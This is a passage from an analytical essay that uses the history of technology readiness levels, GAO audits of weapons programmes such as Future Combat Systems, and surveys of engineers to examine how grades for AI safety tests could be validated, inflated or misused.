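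2. Generalisation: another hundred questions of the same kind would have given about the same result.
3. Extrapolation: a model that does poorly on these questions would also be poor at helping a novice at the bench.
4. Decision: given all that, releasing the model has acceptable consequences.

Agreement between graders supports link 1 but not link 3. A trial with novices would support link 3, though it wouldn't settle link 4.

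Now suppose the developer only wants to decide whether to pay for that trial with novices. A misleadingly high score would cost some money, and the trial would then correct it. If every model that might matter gets the trial anyway, even a misleadingly low score does little damage. The same questions and scoring could be good enough for this decision but not nearly good enough to be the sole basis for a release. A single grade would have to be too low for deciding on the trial or too high for deciding on a release.

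The population being tested matters as well as the decision. A hypothetical test flags 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of harmless ones. Given 10,000 small models, 1% of them dangerous, it would clear 7,920 harmless models and 10 dangerous ones, so about one in 800 cleared models would be dangerous. Given 10,000 leading models, half of them dangerous, it would clear 4,000 harmless models and 500 dangerous ones, so one in nine cleared models would be dangerous. A pass is therefore reassuring for the small models but not for the leading ones, even though the test's error rates are the same for both.

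The obvious reply is to grade a test for a specific use. For example, a test could be at level 6 for deciding which models need a trial with novices, when testers have full access to the model and can retrain it. This is a good reply, and engineers already do something like it. GAO counts an existing technology as critical again when a programme uses it in a new way, and Malas and colleagues note that a readiness level can vary with the capability a user requires. Regulators who accept tests for use in medicine accept them for a stated context of use.

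Vasquez and colleagues have a usable rule for how broad the stated use should be. They grade a project against the scope it claims. If the evidence covers only part of that scope, the project gets the level the evidence supports for the whole scope, which is usually lower. If the project's description limits the scope, they grade it within that limit.

A developer could therefore raise a test's grade by narrowing the claim. That is fine as long as the decision to release the model also relies on the narrow claim. A high grade for "this test measures knowledge of published virology" shouldn't be used to support "this model can't help a novice make a weapon", but it easily could be, because people repeat the grade and drop the qualification.

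Tying grades to uses also gives up some of the simplicity that made a staged scale attractive. With only three uses for each of Kwa's 18 properties, the table would have 54 entries instead of 18. Most would probably be blank or very low, though the blanks would be informative.

### Proving a radio and proving a test

Even a grade tied to one use needs some evidence that the test gives the right answer, and here the comparison with hardware starts to fail.

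Plenty of hardware can't be fully proved in advance either, so the difference is easy to overstate. Sauser and colleagues point out that many military and space systems can't be verified in their operating environment until they are deployed. Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2009) go further in their survey of readiness measures, *A Comprehensive Review and Analysis of Maturity Assessment Approaches*. They write that NASA had no real way to measure maturity before launch, whereas the Defense Department could recreate the relevant conditions on the ground. Software is also hard to grade on the scale. Experts whom GAO consulted said that a software-only system has no physical properties for an assessor to observe.

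Engineers know what a spacecraft is supposed to do, and soon after launch they find out whether it did it. A safety test gives no such sign when it is wrong, so people have to check it against something else, as they would check a thermometer against a better thermometer or melting ice. Specialists call this standard of comparison a criterion.

Harm after release is the natural criterion for a test of whether a model can help someone cause a catastrophe, but even the twenty releases without a catastrophe imagined earlier would give very little information. If each release had carried an independent 14% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, twenty clean releases can't rule out a risk of nearly one in seven per release. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean releases, all similar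 enough to count as repetitions of the same trial. Even that record would only limit how often releases end in catastrophe, and would leave the test's error rate unknown.

To measure how often the test misses a dangerous model, testers need some models that they know, by other means, to be dangerous. Even if they had ten such models and the test flagged them all, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of about 26% by the same standard. Developers could make more by teaching models a harmless stand-in for the dangerous skill and training them to hide it, but then the result would depend on how closely these artificial cases resemble the real ones.

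Acting on the verdict also prevents developers from learning whether it was right. When a test flags a model, a responsible developer adds safeguards or withholds it, so nobody finds out what the model would have done if released without safeguards. False alarms therefore stay hidden, and so do misses, because catastrophes are rare. Radio engineers, by contrast, can switch on a radio they expect to fail and check whether it does.

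These points apply to some safety tests more than others. Cheating on ordinary tasks happens often enough for people to count, and reviewers can inspect the work afterwards. Because project maintainers could say which fixes they would accept, METR was able to show that SWE-bench Verified was too generous. For harms like these, testers can compare a test's results with what happened, and a level that requires this comparison is quite close in meaning to NASA's upper levels.

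Testers can't directly meet the requirements of Kwa's level 7 for catastrophic harms, because it requires extensive checks against downstream outcomes. They could substitute a controlled trial with novices, which is much better than nothing, but they would have to record the substitution along with the grade. Otherwise readers couldn't tell whether a level 7 was based on a simulation or on real events.

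## What audits and statistics show about readiness levels and outcomes

Defence programmes have budgets and deadlines, so auditors can check whether weapons that start with mature technologies turn out better than those that start with immature ones. Most of the evidence comes from GAO and covers cost and schedule. Much less of it covers whether the finished weapon worked, which would be closer to what people need to know about a safety test.

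### GAO's study of 23 technologies

GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) argued that the whole Defense Department should adopt readiness levels or something like them. GAO had studied 23 technologies, 19 from five weapon programmes and four from two companies, Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. It asked the managers of each technology what level it had been at when it entered a product. The levels ranged from 2, for a sensor meant to find tanks by their sound, to 9, for a submarine periscope that sends its pictures down a cable.

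GAO then compared the levels with what had happened to the products. Comanche was an Army helicopter, and BAT was an Army weapon for attacking tanks at long range.

| Product | Levels of its technologies at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8, 8 | None | None |

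GAO concluded that the levels could forecast the consequences of starting with immature technology. (Its 2020 guide was more careful, and denied that a readiness assessment predicts cost or schedule.)

The explanation is plausible. In a laboratory, a small team expects some tests to fail, and a delay does little harm. Once a product is in development, many engineers are waiting for the result. A military manager who asks for an extra year may also lose the funding for the next phase, and so is tempted to continue and hope the technology works. Industry experts told GAO that fixing a problem before product development costs about a tenth as much as fixing it afterwards. The Army launched BAT when the tank-finding sensor existed only in paper studies, and took more than six years to build a prototype of the sensor.

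Within the Comanche programme, the rotor and engine started at level 5 and gave relatively little trouble. The infrared sensor for night flying and the integrated avionics started at level 3. About ten years later, neither had got past level 5, and both had contributed to the overruns.

### How much the study can support

The table has only four rows, so even if readiness had nothing to do with outcomes, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two products in trouble were the two with the lowest levels. They were also the two military products, so the table can't separate the effect of immature technology from everything else that differs between the Army and Ford. Technologies in the same product share an outcome, so the 13 technologies in the table don't provide 13 separate results. GAO had no outcomes for the other ten because three of the weapon programmes were too recent and Ford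 had decided against putting its night-vision system in a car.

GAO also took the levels at different stages, the commercial ones at the start of product development and the military ones at programme launch, which usually comes years earlier. By the time BAT reached the stage that GAO considers comparable to a commercial launch, its sensor had risen from level 2 to level 5. That was still well below the Jaguar's 8, but the gap was narrower than it looks in the table.

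Managers assigned the levels afterwards, when many of them knew how their projects had turned out. A manager whose project had overrun might well remember the technology as less mature than it had seemed at the time. Some of the ratings are also hard to reconcile with the definitions. Officials gave the periscope a 9 after sea trials aboard the USS Memphis, an older submarine, but in GAO's hypothetical example, a radio demonstrated aboard a surrogate aircraft gets only a 7. Hughes's solar cells got a 6, the level for ground tests, although Hughes had already used them on an earlier satellite.

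GAO chose the companies because they were known for developing advanced products quickly, and such companies probably do many things well. Ford's product managers could refuse a technology, and they turned down the night-vision system at level 8 because it cost too much. Comanche's product manager lacked that power. When he asked to relax the requirements because the technologies might not be ready in time, the officials who set them thought he was too averse to risk and refused. A high level at launch may therefore partly reflect managers' power to refuse a technology. A rule that required the level without giving managers that power might achieve much less than the table suggests.

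GAO acknowledged that immature technology was only one of many reasons for Comanche's overruns. Changes to the programme's scope, funding and pace also contributed.

One of the study's good examples also turned out badly later. The Marine Corps delayed its new amphibious vehicle by four years, until the engine had reached level 6, and in 1999 the programme was within 15% of its cost and schedule estimates. In 2011 the Defense Department announced it was cancelling the vehicle, by then renamed, after steep cost increases and poor reliability in trials.

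Starting a weapon program based on paper studies probably does some harm. But four outcomes are too few to measure how much, or to show whether level 6 is much safer than level 5.

### From advice to law

GAO wanted the department to require about level 7 before committing to develop and produce a weapon. The department endorsed the use of readiness levels in 2001. Its May 2003 policy, quoted in GAO's record of the 1999 recommendations, called for technology demonstrated in a relevant environment "or, preferably in an operational environment". A relevant environment reproduces the important conditions of real use and corresponds roughly to level 6, while an operational environment corresponds to level 7. The policy therefore required only about level 6, with level 7 as a preference, but GAO still marked the recommendations as implemented.

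A 2006 law went further by requiring a senior official to certify that a major programme's technology had worked in a relevant environment before the programme could enter development. Managers had once given readiness ratings to help some auditors, but a rating could now delay a programme worth billions.

The scale then spread to European research funding, where calls for proposals began to specify the levels that projects should start from or reach. In a history of the scale, Héder criticizes this move and concludes that the scale became less concrete and less sophisticated as it spread beyond spaceflight. This may be because engineers can list the conditions a satellite part will meet in orbit, but a "relevant environment" for a new teaching method is much harder to define.

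### Statistics from larger samples

Nine years after the law introduced the requirement, Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015) wrote in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* that nobody had yet published research on how this guidance related to changes in weapons' costs and schedules. They measured technology maturity by the readiness levels of critical technologies, and design maturity by the share of design drawings ready for release, both during the main development phase. Programmes with mature designs had less cost growth and less delay. Those with mature technology had less delay but not less cost growth.

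That combination is strange because delay usually costs money. But many other factors change a weapon's cost, including decisions to buy more of it, and they could hide a moderate effect.

In 2018, GAO began its own statistical analysis of whether programmes that had followed certain practices had less growth in unit cost and schedule. The first analysis, which GAO called exploratory, covered 15 programmes that were completed or already in production. Three of the eight practices tested had a statistically significant link with better results. One of the three was demonstrating all critical technologies, in nearly final form, in a relevant environment before development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) expanded the analysis to 17 programmes and reports the same three practices.

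Technology maturity then dropped off the list. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) names three significant practices, all of them about the design or the whole system:

- holding a preliminary design review, an early formal check of the whole design, before development starts
- releasing at least 90% of the design drawings by the critical design review, when the design is supposed to be stable
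- testing a prototype of the integrated system by that same review

GAO found the same three practices in 2021 and again in the 2022 edition of its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between programmes that followed each practice and those that didn't. The first figure in each cell is the reduction in unit cost growth, and the second is the reduction in schedule growth.

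| Year | Programmes | Early design review | 90% of drawings | Integrated prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 21 | 46.7 / 34.7 | 50.6 / 40.0 | Not listed / 29.9 |
| 2021 | 24 | 43.3 / 34.1 | 53.3 / 50.3 | 29.1 / 30.2 |
| 2022 | 27 | 36.4 / 31.7 | 49.0 / 46.1 | 26.4 / 31.4 |

In the 2020 figures, unit costs fell by 5.5% in programmes that had released their drawings on time and rose by 45.1% in the others.

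Technology maturity may still matter even though it dropped off the list. GAO explains that it didn't have enough data to find a significant result for several practices, because too few programmes had adopted them. It doesn't report a separate result for technology maturity, so readers can't tell whether the link weakened or GAO was unable to test it. Even a large benefit would also be hard to detect if nearly every programme met a requirement, because there would be few programmes left to compare them with.

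The three remaining practices also call for some caution. The samples grew by only a few programmes a year, so each analysis largely repeats the one before. GAO also tested eight practices against two outcomes, and sixteen independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 56% of the time if no practice had any effect. Chance alone wouldn't normally make three practices significant for both outcomes, but programmes aren't assigned to practices at random. Design drawings for a simple weapon are easier to finish on time, and that weapon would probably have stayed closer to budget anyway.

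In 2022, GAO found that programmes that had tried out their critical manufacturing processes on a pilot production line had more schedule growth than those that hadn't, and it had no explanation. Perhaps programmes already in trouble were more likely to build a pilot line. If so, the same kind of selection could be making the other practices look more effective than they are.

Still, Katz and colleagues and GAO both found that the maturity of the design was more broadly linked to outcomes than the maturity of its separate technologies. This fits the criticism that motivated the system readiness index, because an integrated prototype directly tests the connections between parts.

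### The 2026 assessment

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programmes that will cost more than $2.4 trillion in total. Major programmes are now expected to take over 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. The assessment's main recommendation concerns technology maturity.

Since 2018 the Defense Department has put many expensive programmes on a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition, which is supposed to produce a working prototype or start delivering equipment within five years. The department's policy doesn't clearly require mature technology at the start. GAO counts a technology as mature at level 7, or level 6 for satellites. By that standard, 18 of the 40 programmes that joined the fast track between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. Eight of the 18 are apparently still on the fast track, and seven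 of those still have immature technologies.

GAO contrasts them with the F-15EX fighter, whose critical technologies were all at level 7 or higher and which reached full-rate production within five years. The contrast is fair but limited, because the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972. Its technologies were mature largely because the programme was less ambitious, and such a programme should finish sooner. GAO doesn't give completion rates for all the programmes that started with mature technologies and all those that didn't, which would have been more informative than one success.

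A little evidence comes from warnings made before programmes ran late. In 2021 GAO singled out three fast-track programmes that planned to take technologies from laboratory tests to a fully demonstrated system in two to four years. It warned that moving up a single level can take several years. A year later GAO reported that one of them, an Air Force missile, was running 11 months late after failed booster tests. Another, an Army cannon, needed a waiver for an extra year, partly because an assessment had found that its technologies needed more work. An early warning is better evidence than a level assigned after the overrun. But other fast-track programmes were also late, and the cannon's officials also blamed the pandemic and a shortage of test ammunition.

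Some failures in the 2026 assessment had causes other than immature technology. The Navy cut its new frigate programme from 20 ships to two after years of design instability. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion. GAO had earlier criticised that programme for not incorporating user feedback, which readiness levels don't measure.

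GAO now recommends that fast-track programmes either start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately. The department agreed, as it had with much of GAO's similar advice in 1999.

### When a level becomes a condition

The managers in the 1999 study had little to gain from a high rating, but under the 2006 law a programme's start could depend on one.

In its 2021 survey of major programmes, GAO found that 22 of the 31 it could score had demonstrated all their critical technologies in a relevant environment before development, roughly as the law requires. Officials can waive the requirement in some circumstances. GAO also recommends demonstrating the technologies in a realistic environment, a stricter test that the law doesn't impose. Only three of the 28 programmes it could score on this test had done so. Of the eight practices, the relevant-environment demonstration was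 the only one that more than half of the surveyed programmes had carried out.

So programmes mostly do what the law requires and rarely go further. The law may have kept some of the 22 from starting development with less mature technology. Some assessors may also have found ways to rate level 5 technologies as level 6. GAO would need independent assessments of the same technologies to separate these explanations.

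Where two assessments exist, they sometimes disagree. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) describes a case from GAO's latest assessment involving a missile meant to replace the Army's Stinger. The Army's programme office judged some of the critical technologies less mature than the contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, had reported. Officials weren't sure why, but suggested the contractors might have read the definitions less strictly.

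Ratings can also fall when someone checks them. In 2022 the Navy's office for a hypersonic weapon found inconsistencies in its earlier reports and lowered several of the readiness levels. That year, GAO also noted that three technologies in three fast-track programmes had gone from mature to immature since the previous assessment. These corrections don't prove that anybody was gaming the scale. Some of the errors were probably honest, because the definitions are loose enough to allow both honest mistakes and gaming.

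A programme can also avoid a low rating by not naming any critical technologies, since only those get a level. Eleven fast-track programmes since 2018 started without naming any. Some may have had none, for example because they relied on commercial products. But the Army named the critical technologies of its XM30 infantry vehicle only seven years after putting it on the fast track, and several turned out to be immature. If all 11 programmes are among the 40 that GAO counted, at most 11 of the 40 started with technologies that someone had rated mature.

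Requiring a readiness level can reduce overruns even while it makes the level a worse predictor of them. Suppose 50 programmes start at level 6 and a fifth of them overrun, while another 50 start at level 4 and four-fifths of them overrun. In total 50 overrun, and the level is a good guide to which ones will. Then a law requires level 6. Half of the weaker programmes do the extra work and become as likely to stay within budget and schedule as the stronger ones, and the other half get the rating from a lenient assessor without changing anything. Only 35 programmes now overrun. But all 100 are rated level 6, so the level no longer distinguishes between them, and a programme with that rating has a 35% chance of overrunning instead of 20%.

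No study by GAO or by Katz and colleagues compares programmes rated level 6 before the law with those rated level 6 after it, so how far this has happened is unknown. It matters more to someone relying on the level to judge one programme than to a legislator, who may care mainly about the total number of overruns.

The people deciding on a release would use a grade for AI safety tests in the second way, as evidence about a particular test. If a release required Kwa's level 6, a developer grading its own tests would have the same reason as a missile contractor to read the definitions generously. The Army's programme office found the disagreement over the missile by assessing every critical technology itself.

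## How readiness assessments have failed in practice

An inflated rating is only one way for a readiness assessment to fail. Officials may know that a technology is immature and start the programme anyway. Assessors may fail to list something the system depends on as a critical technology. Engineers may have demonstrated a technology in conditions that differed materially from real use.

All four problems affected Future Combat Systems, the US Army's plan to replace most of its heavy equipment with lighter vehicles, robots, drones and sensors linked by a wireless network. Soldiers who could see and hit the enemy first would supposedly not need heavy armour. A law required GAO to report on the programme every year, so the record of how its ratings changed, and often why, is unusually full.

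### Starting before the technology was ready

The Army began development in May 2003 with 18 planned systems and gave itself five and a half years to reach a production decision. *Defense Acquisitions* (Francis, 2004), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, points out that the Army had needed longer than that to develop a single major system.

The Defense Department's minimum for starting development was level 6, but the Army also accepted technologies below that level if it expected them to reach it by a design review in July 2006. This let the Army substitute a forecast for a demonstration, and the forecast was wrong. In 2003 the Army expected every critical technology to reach level 6 by 2006, but in January 2009 four still hadn't.

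Nobody had hidden the low ratings. Army officials admitted to GAO that the programme hadn't really been ready for development, but they had wanted to create "irreversible momentum", which Army leaders thought they needed to change the Army's culture. The leaders also believed the risks were manageable, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006). An Army source quoted in a news article, *Report: Army Future Combat in Peril, Generals Knew All Along* (2004), said there was a good plan for dealing with the immature technologies. The Army said Congress had been "fully briefed up front".

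Taking a known risk isn't necessarily a mistake. An army that only started with proven technology might never build anything new. Francis also praises parts of the concept, such as designing the weapons from the start to work together. But once a programme has irreversible momentum, later assessments are nearly useless, because even the lowest rating can't stop it. The Army planned to go into production even if some elements weren't ready, so a better assessment in 2003 would probably have changed very little. Better grades for safety tests would change just as little at an AI developer that had already committed to a release date.

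### Were 42 of 44 technologies immature?

Nextgov's *GAO Guide Helps Agencies Tell When Emerging Tech is Primetime Ready* (2016) reported that 42 of the programme's 44 critical technologies hadn't reached maturity halfway through its timeline. Nextgov took the figure from a draft of the guide to readiness assessments by GAO, which kept it in the final version.

It goes back to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), which uses the Army's own ratings. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) adds a later year:

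| | Level 7 or higher | Level 6 | Level 5 or lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 2003 | 0 | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| August 2006 | 1 | 34 | 11 | 46 |
| July 2007 | 2 | 30 | 12 | 44 |
| January 2009 | 3 | 37 | 4 | 44 |

In July 2007, 42 technologies were below level 7, the standard GAO recommends. Only 12 were below level 6, the department's minimum. So the press figure is accurate, but a reader who doesn't know which threshold GAO used may assume that all 42 barely worked.

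One could also argue for 44. The two technologies at level 7 were a system for monitoring and treating casualties and the Excalibur guided artillery shell. The Army based the casualty system's rating on equipment it was already giving to brigades with Stryker vehicles, but it hadn't yet built the vehicles that would carry the system in Future Combat Systems. Existing howitzers fired the shell, but the Army had reported a risk that it wouldn't be fully compatible with the programme's new cannon. If a level applies to a particular design in a particular setting, as Mankins thought, neither technology clearly qualified for level 7 in this programme.

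(Nextgov also calls Future Combat Systems a "5-year, $12 billion program". That was the time and money already spent. The Army's estimate for the whole programme was $160.9 billion.)

The 2004 testimony has a similar problem. Francis said about 75% of the technologies were below level 7 at the start, but GAO's later table shows all of them below level 7. The share below level 6 was 42 of 52, or 81%, which is closer to the testimony's figure.

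GAO and the Army disagreed about when a technology should count as mature. Army engineers stopped tracking a technology once it reached level 6, because they considered any later work to be system integration. GAO replied that integration often means adapting a technology to the space, weight and power available in a vehicle, and that this is largely what reaching level 7 involves. GAO seems to have the better argument, since an engine that works but doesn't fit the vehicle still needs work from engine designers. But even by the Army's standard, more than a quarter of the technologies were immature after four years of development.

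### Ratings that were too generous

An independent team found that 18 of the programme's 49 critical technologies had reached level 6, and predicted that 22 would do so by 2006. The programme office then reported that 35 of 46 had reached it. In March 2007 GAO called this notable progress but doubted that all 35 ratings were right.

Several technologies had jumped from level 4, a rough laboratory version, to level 6. One was a small drone's ducted fan, a propeller enclosed in a ring. Most people considered it immature until a single demonstration in demanding conditions convinced Army leaders that it was at level 6. It may have been, but one success can easily be due to luck, and NASA's definitions don't specify how many successes a level requires.

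The rating for active protection was more clearly wrong. This system was supposed to detect incoming rockets and destroy them before they hit, which made it vital for vehicles with light armour. The programme office rated it at level 6, while a separate Army study gave level 5 to the Raytheon design that the programme had selected. GAO later explained that the higher rating came from a different concept, which the Army had decided not to develop. The Army lowered the rating to 5 the following year.

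This mistake can happen without anyone being dishonest or even especially optimistic. The list had an entry called "active protection system", and the entry kept its level when the design changed. A safety test could easily keep its old grade in the same way if its developers replaced the tasks or the elicitation method but not the name.

By 2008 the Army had lowered the ratings of seven technologies since the programme began, and five were still rated below an earlier assessment. Software for preventing collisions between aircraft and other objects over the battlefield had dropped from 6 to 5. Some of these changes are to the Army's credit, because if a programme's ratings are never lowered, its assessors probably aren't checking carefully.

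In 2007 outside reviewers lowered the rating for a munition's guidance system, and in 2008 they questioned the Army's level 6 ratings for three network technologies. When GAO published its 2009 report, reviewers had not yet confirmed the ratings for 13 of the 37 technologies that the Army put at level 6. If they had rejected all 13, the share of technologies at level 6 or higher would have fallen from 91% to 61%. They probably wouldn't have rejected them all, but Congress had told the department to establish whether every technology was at level 6 before deciding the programme's future, so the unconfirmed ratings could have affected the decision.

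In a related Army programme, an outside check worked earlier. The Warfighter Information Network-Tactical (WIN-T) was a communications network that Future Combat Systems relied on but didn't manage. GAO reported in 2007 that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had refused to agree with part of WIN-T's readiness assessment. The programme manager responded by updating the evidence to "reaffirm" the original estimates, which sounds as though the conclusion was already decided. By the next year the Army had lowered two of WIN-T's ratings, though GAO doesn't say whether they were the disputed ones.

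### What was missing from the list

The Army cut its list of critical technologies for Future Combat Systems from 52 to 44, which makes it hard to compare the share that had reached a given readiness level in different years. Between 2006 and 2007 the Army advanced six technologies, yet the share at level 6 or higher fell from 76% to 73%, partly because some of the removed technologies had been close to full maturity. Removing immature ones would have made the programme look better even if no engineering work had been done.

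The bigger omission was probably everything the programme needed but didn't control. The Army thought Future Combat Systems might have to work with as many as 170 other programmes, and it considered 52 of them essential. Some of these supplied technologies on the list, but many didn't, and they had their own managers, budgets and schedules. For example, the Army wanted to put an upgraded Javelin missile on a small armed robot, but the Javelin programme had no money for the upgrade. The Army also chose an air-burst round for its infantry vehicles, then found in its own analysis that the round couldn't do part of the job.

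None of this would show up as a low readiness level, and neither would unfinished work on the connections between systems. The programme eventually needed about 500 documents describing how pairs of systems would fit together mechanically, electrically and in software. The Army and Boeing, its main contractor, had finished 61 by late 2007.

A readiness assessment can list an item without listing its weak parts, as happened with the Joint Tactical Radio System, a family of software-based radios for vehicles and soldiers. The version for ground vehicles entered product development in 2002, and five years later the Army still couldn't get enough power out of it within the limits on size and weight. The assessment for Future Combat Systems nevertheless rated the radios at level 6. The radio programme's office disagreed, because three technologies inside the radio weren't mature enough for the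 whole radio to be at level 6.

Whoever writes the list therefore affects the result. An assessor who enters "radio" as one item might give it a 6, while someone who enters its parts separately will find three that fall short. By early 2009 the Army still had no outside confirmation of the 6 for the vehicle radio. Army officials thought the network technologies, including the radio, wouldn't fully meet the programme's requirements until about 2017 or 2018, even with more money.

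### Demonstrations in the wrong conditions

The wireless network was supposed to replace heavy armour, so its performance mattered more than almost anything else in the programme. A brigade might need as many as 5,000 radios, or nodes, on the network, but according to GAO, the Army had tested it with 30.

In networks of this kind, moving radios relay messages for one another instead of using fixed towers, and performance gets worse as more radios join. Thirty radios can form 435 pairs, and 5,000 can form about 12.5 million. Most of those pairs would never need to communicate, but it's still hard to predict from the small network how the large one will behave. Even if the 30 radios had worked perfectly, the Army would have learned little about whether a brigade could rely on them.

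Other demonstrations had the same weakness. Engines had achieved the required power for their size, but not at the total power the vehicles needed. Army engineers had tested recipes for lightweight armour on small samples before trying larger pieces. In 2008 they claimed level 6 for the first version, but the Army planned to use that version only on prototypes. The armour for the first production vehicles wasn't due to reach level 6 until 2012.

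Francis attributes the problems with the F/A-22 fighter's avionics, its onboard electronics, to their not reaching level 7, which requires a realistic demonstration, until late in the programme. The problems emerged during development, when they were expensive to fix, and they caused large cost increases and delayed testing.

The Army relied heavily on simulation to assess Future Combat Systems as a whole. Based on modelling that began in 2003, its representative for the soldiers who would use the equipment expected the new brigades to be at least as good as existing ones. The representative still expected this after the Army cut the number of systems from 18 to 14, although the Army never directly compared the two versions. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the department, warned that simulations almost certainly miss important aspects of how such systems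 behave in the field.

Even accurate ratings for every technology would not have shown how the technologies would perform together. GAO asks what would happen if the network, the active protection and the armour each fell 10% short. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer independently stops 80% of the threats that reach it. Then 0.8% get through all three (0.2³). If each layer falls 10% short and stops only 72%, about 2.2% get through (0.28³), nearly three times as many. A commander might well accept the shortfall in any one layer but not the total.

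The programme ended in 2009, according to a RAND Corporation history (Pernin and colleagues, 2012), although some of its work continued in follow-on programmes. GAO's guide gives the date as 2011, perhaps because GAO counts some of that later work. GAO attributes the programme's end to technical challenges, the Army's strategy, cost and a lack of oversight, so it can't be blamed on a bad readiness assessment.

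### What users of the scale report

Auditors mostly see programmes that are large and in trouble. For *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (2015), Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar interviewed managers and engineers at a wider range of organisations: NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google. They also collected the organisations' own guidelines where they could. They picked out every mention of a difficulty with readiness levels and grouped the difficulties into 15 challenges.

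Seven of the challenges concern complicated systems, six concern planning and review, and two concern whether the ratings are valid. Several closely match the failures in the Army's programme.

An engineering manager at John Deere said that the person who favours a technology will "inevitably" rate it higher than everybody else. Organisations sometimes have little choice but to let developers rate their own work, because the person who knows a complex technology best is often the one developing it. The scale's definitions don't help much. A risk manager at Bombardier described review meetings in which one person wants a specific test and another thinks a simulation is enough, although both have read the same definition. Alstom's divisions use at least three different versions of the scale.

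The organisations also differ in which technologies they rate. Oil and gas companies often rate every piece of equipment, which a consultant described as putting each nut and bolt in a spreadsheet. Raytheon rates only the critical technologies, which takes less work but risks missing one. The team also has to look for new critical technologies whenever the design changes.

When a technology misses the required level, somebody has to decide whether the project can continue. At BP, 15 people have to sign a waiver, including engineers, independent verifiers and vice presidents. This may not lead to better decisions, but it records who accepted the risk. At the Defense Department, the official in charge of the milestone decides, based on the project manager's plan for reducing the risk. Olechowski and colleagues found no formal procedure at the other organisations, even though missing a level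 is common.

BP's experience also shows a limit of rating a system by its least mature part. A blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency, was at level 3 because its new valves had never been tested under the sea and were at level 3 themselves. This alarmed management, but an engineering manager explained that a test in a pressure chamber could quickly raise the valves to level 5. The rating correctly reflected the weak part but didn't show how easy that part was to fix.

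Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*, asked which of the 15 challenges mattered most. They sent the survey to about 5,370 members of the International Council on Systems Engineering and also posted it in online groups. They got 190 responses, 167 of them usable, and 113 people completed the ranking.

The ranking used best-worst scaling. Each person saw 15 sets of five challenges and picked the most and least critical in each set. Every challenge appeared five times, so one person's score for it could range from −5 (always the least critical) to 5 (always the most critical). This method forces people to choose between challenges, whereas people asked to rate each one separately might rate them all as important.

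| Rank | Challenge | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrating a technology with the rest of the system | 1.83 |
| 2 | Maturity of the interfaces between components | 1.47 |
| 3 | Rating a proven system after a change to a component or its environment | 1.30 |
| 4 | Measuring the maturity of the whole system | 0.88 |
| 8 | Deciding which technologies to assess | 0.24 |
| 9 | Subjectivity of the ratings | 0.15 |
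| 11 | Waivers | −0.81 |
| 15 | Displaying the results visually | −2.67 |

Respondents picked integration as the most critical challenge in 42% of the sets that included it, about twice the 20% expected by chance. The top four and bottom two challenges kept their positions however Tomaschek and colleagues divided the respondents. The order in the middle isn't meaningful, because the scores were too close and respondents disagreed too much. They disagreed about subjectivity in particular, choosing it as the most critical challenge 123 times and as the least critical 106 times.

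The top two challenges can arise even when every rating is correct, because components that each deserve a high level can still fail to work together. This fits GAO's later finding that design reviews and integrated prototypes were more clearly linked to cost and schedule than technology maturity was. A safety test might have the same problem if its tasks, scoring rule and threshold were each sound but came from three teams with different threats in mind.

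The sample gives some reason for caution, however. About three-quarters of the respondents belonged to a professional body for systems engineers, whose job is to make parts work together, so they would naturally notice integration problems. Almost two-thirds held leadership positions, and people who assign or approve ratings may be slow to name their own bias as the main problem. Only a small fraction of the people invited took part. The survey is decent evidence of what worries systems engineers, but it can't show how often each problem spoils an assessment.

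The journal article *Technology readiness levels: Shortcomings and improvement opportunities* (Olechowski, Eppinger, Joglekar and colleagues, 2020) combines 19 interviews in seven organisations with the best-worst survey that followed. It again finds that the challenges of complex systems matter most to users, but it appears to rest on the same interviews and survey as the earlier work, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation. It adds that these challenges remained the most critical even though other researchers had already written about them, which suggests that users weren't satisfied with the available fixes. Engineers at John Deere had tried the system readiness level on one project and given up when the mathematics didn't work.

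### GAO's guide to better assessments

GAO's answer to these problems is the assessment guide it published in 2020, after seven years of work with more than 180 experts. GAO sets out five steps:

1. Plan the assessment and select the team.
2. Identify the critical technologies.
3. Assess them.
4. Write the report.
5. Use the findings.

An assessment that follows the steps well should be credible, objective, reliable and useful. One would want roughly the same qualities in a grade for a safety test. But an assessment could be credible, objective and reliable and still not be useful if the people in charge ignored it.

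The second step is meant to prevent omissions from the list, and the third to prevent generous ratings and unsuitable demonstrations. Independent review is a large part of the remedy. According to Nextgov, the checklists in the 2016 draft called for independent review teams and verified information. The final guide also encourages project teams to assess their own technologies more often and less formally to find problems early. But GAO advises against shortcuts when an official is about to commit a lot of money.

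GAO has found that overly optimistic assumptions about maturing a technology led to higher costs and delays in many programmes. Experts told it that many programme managers and technology developers (often contractors) assume they can deliver the latest technology on a tight budget, without evidence that it will work in its real environment. GAO also hopes that assessments will protect managers from being "coerced" into accepting immature technologies, which suggests that optimism among senior leaders may be as much of a problem as optimism among developers.

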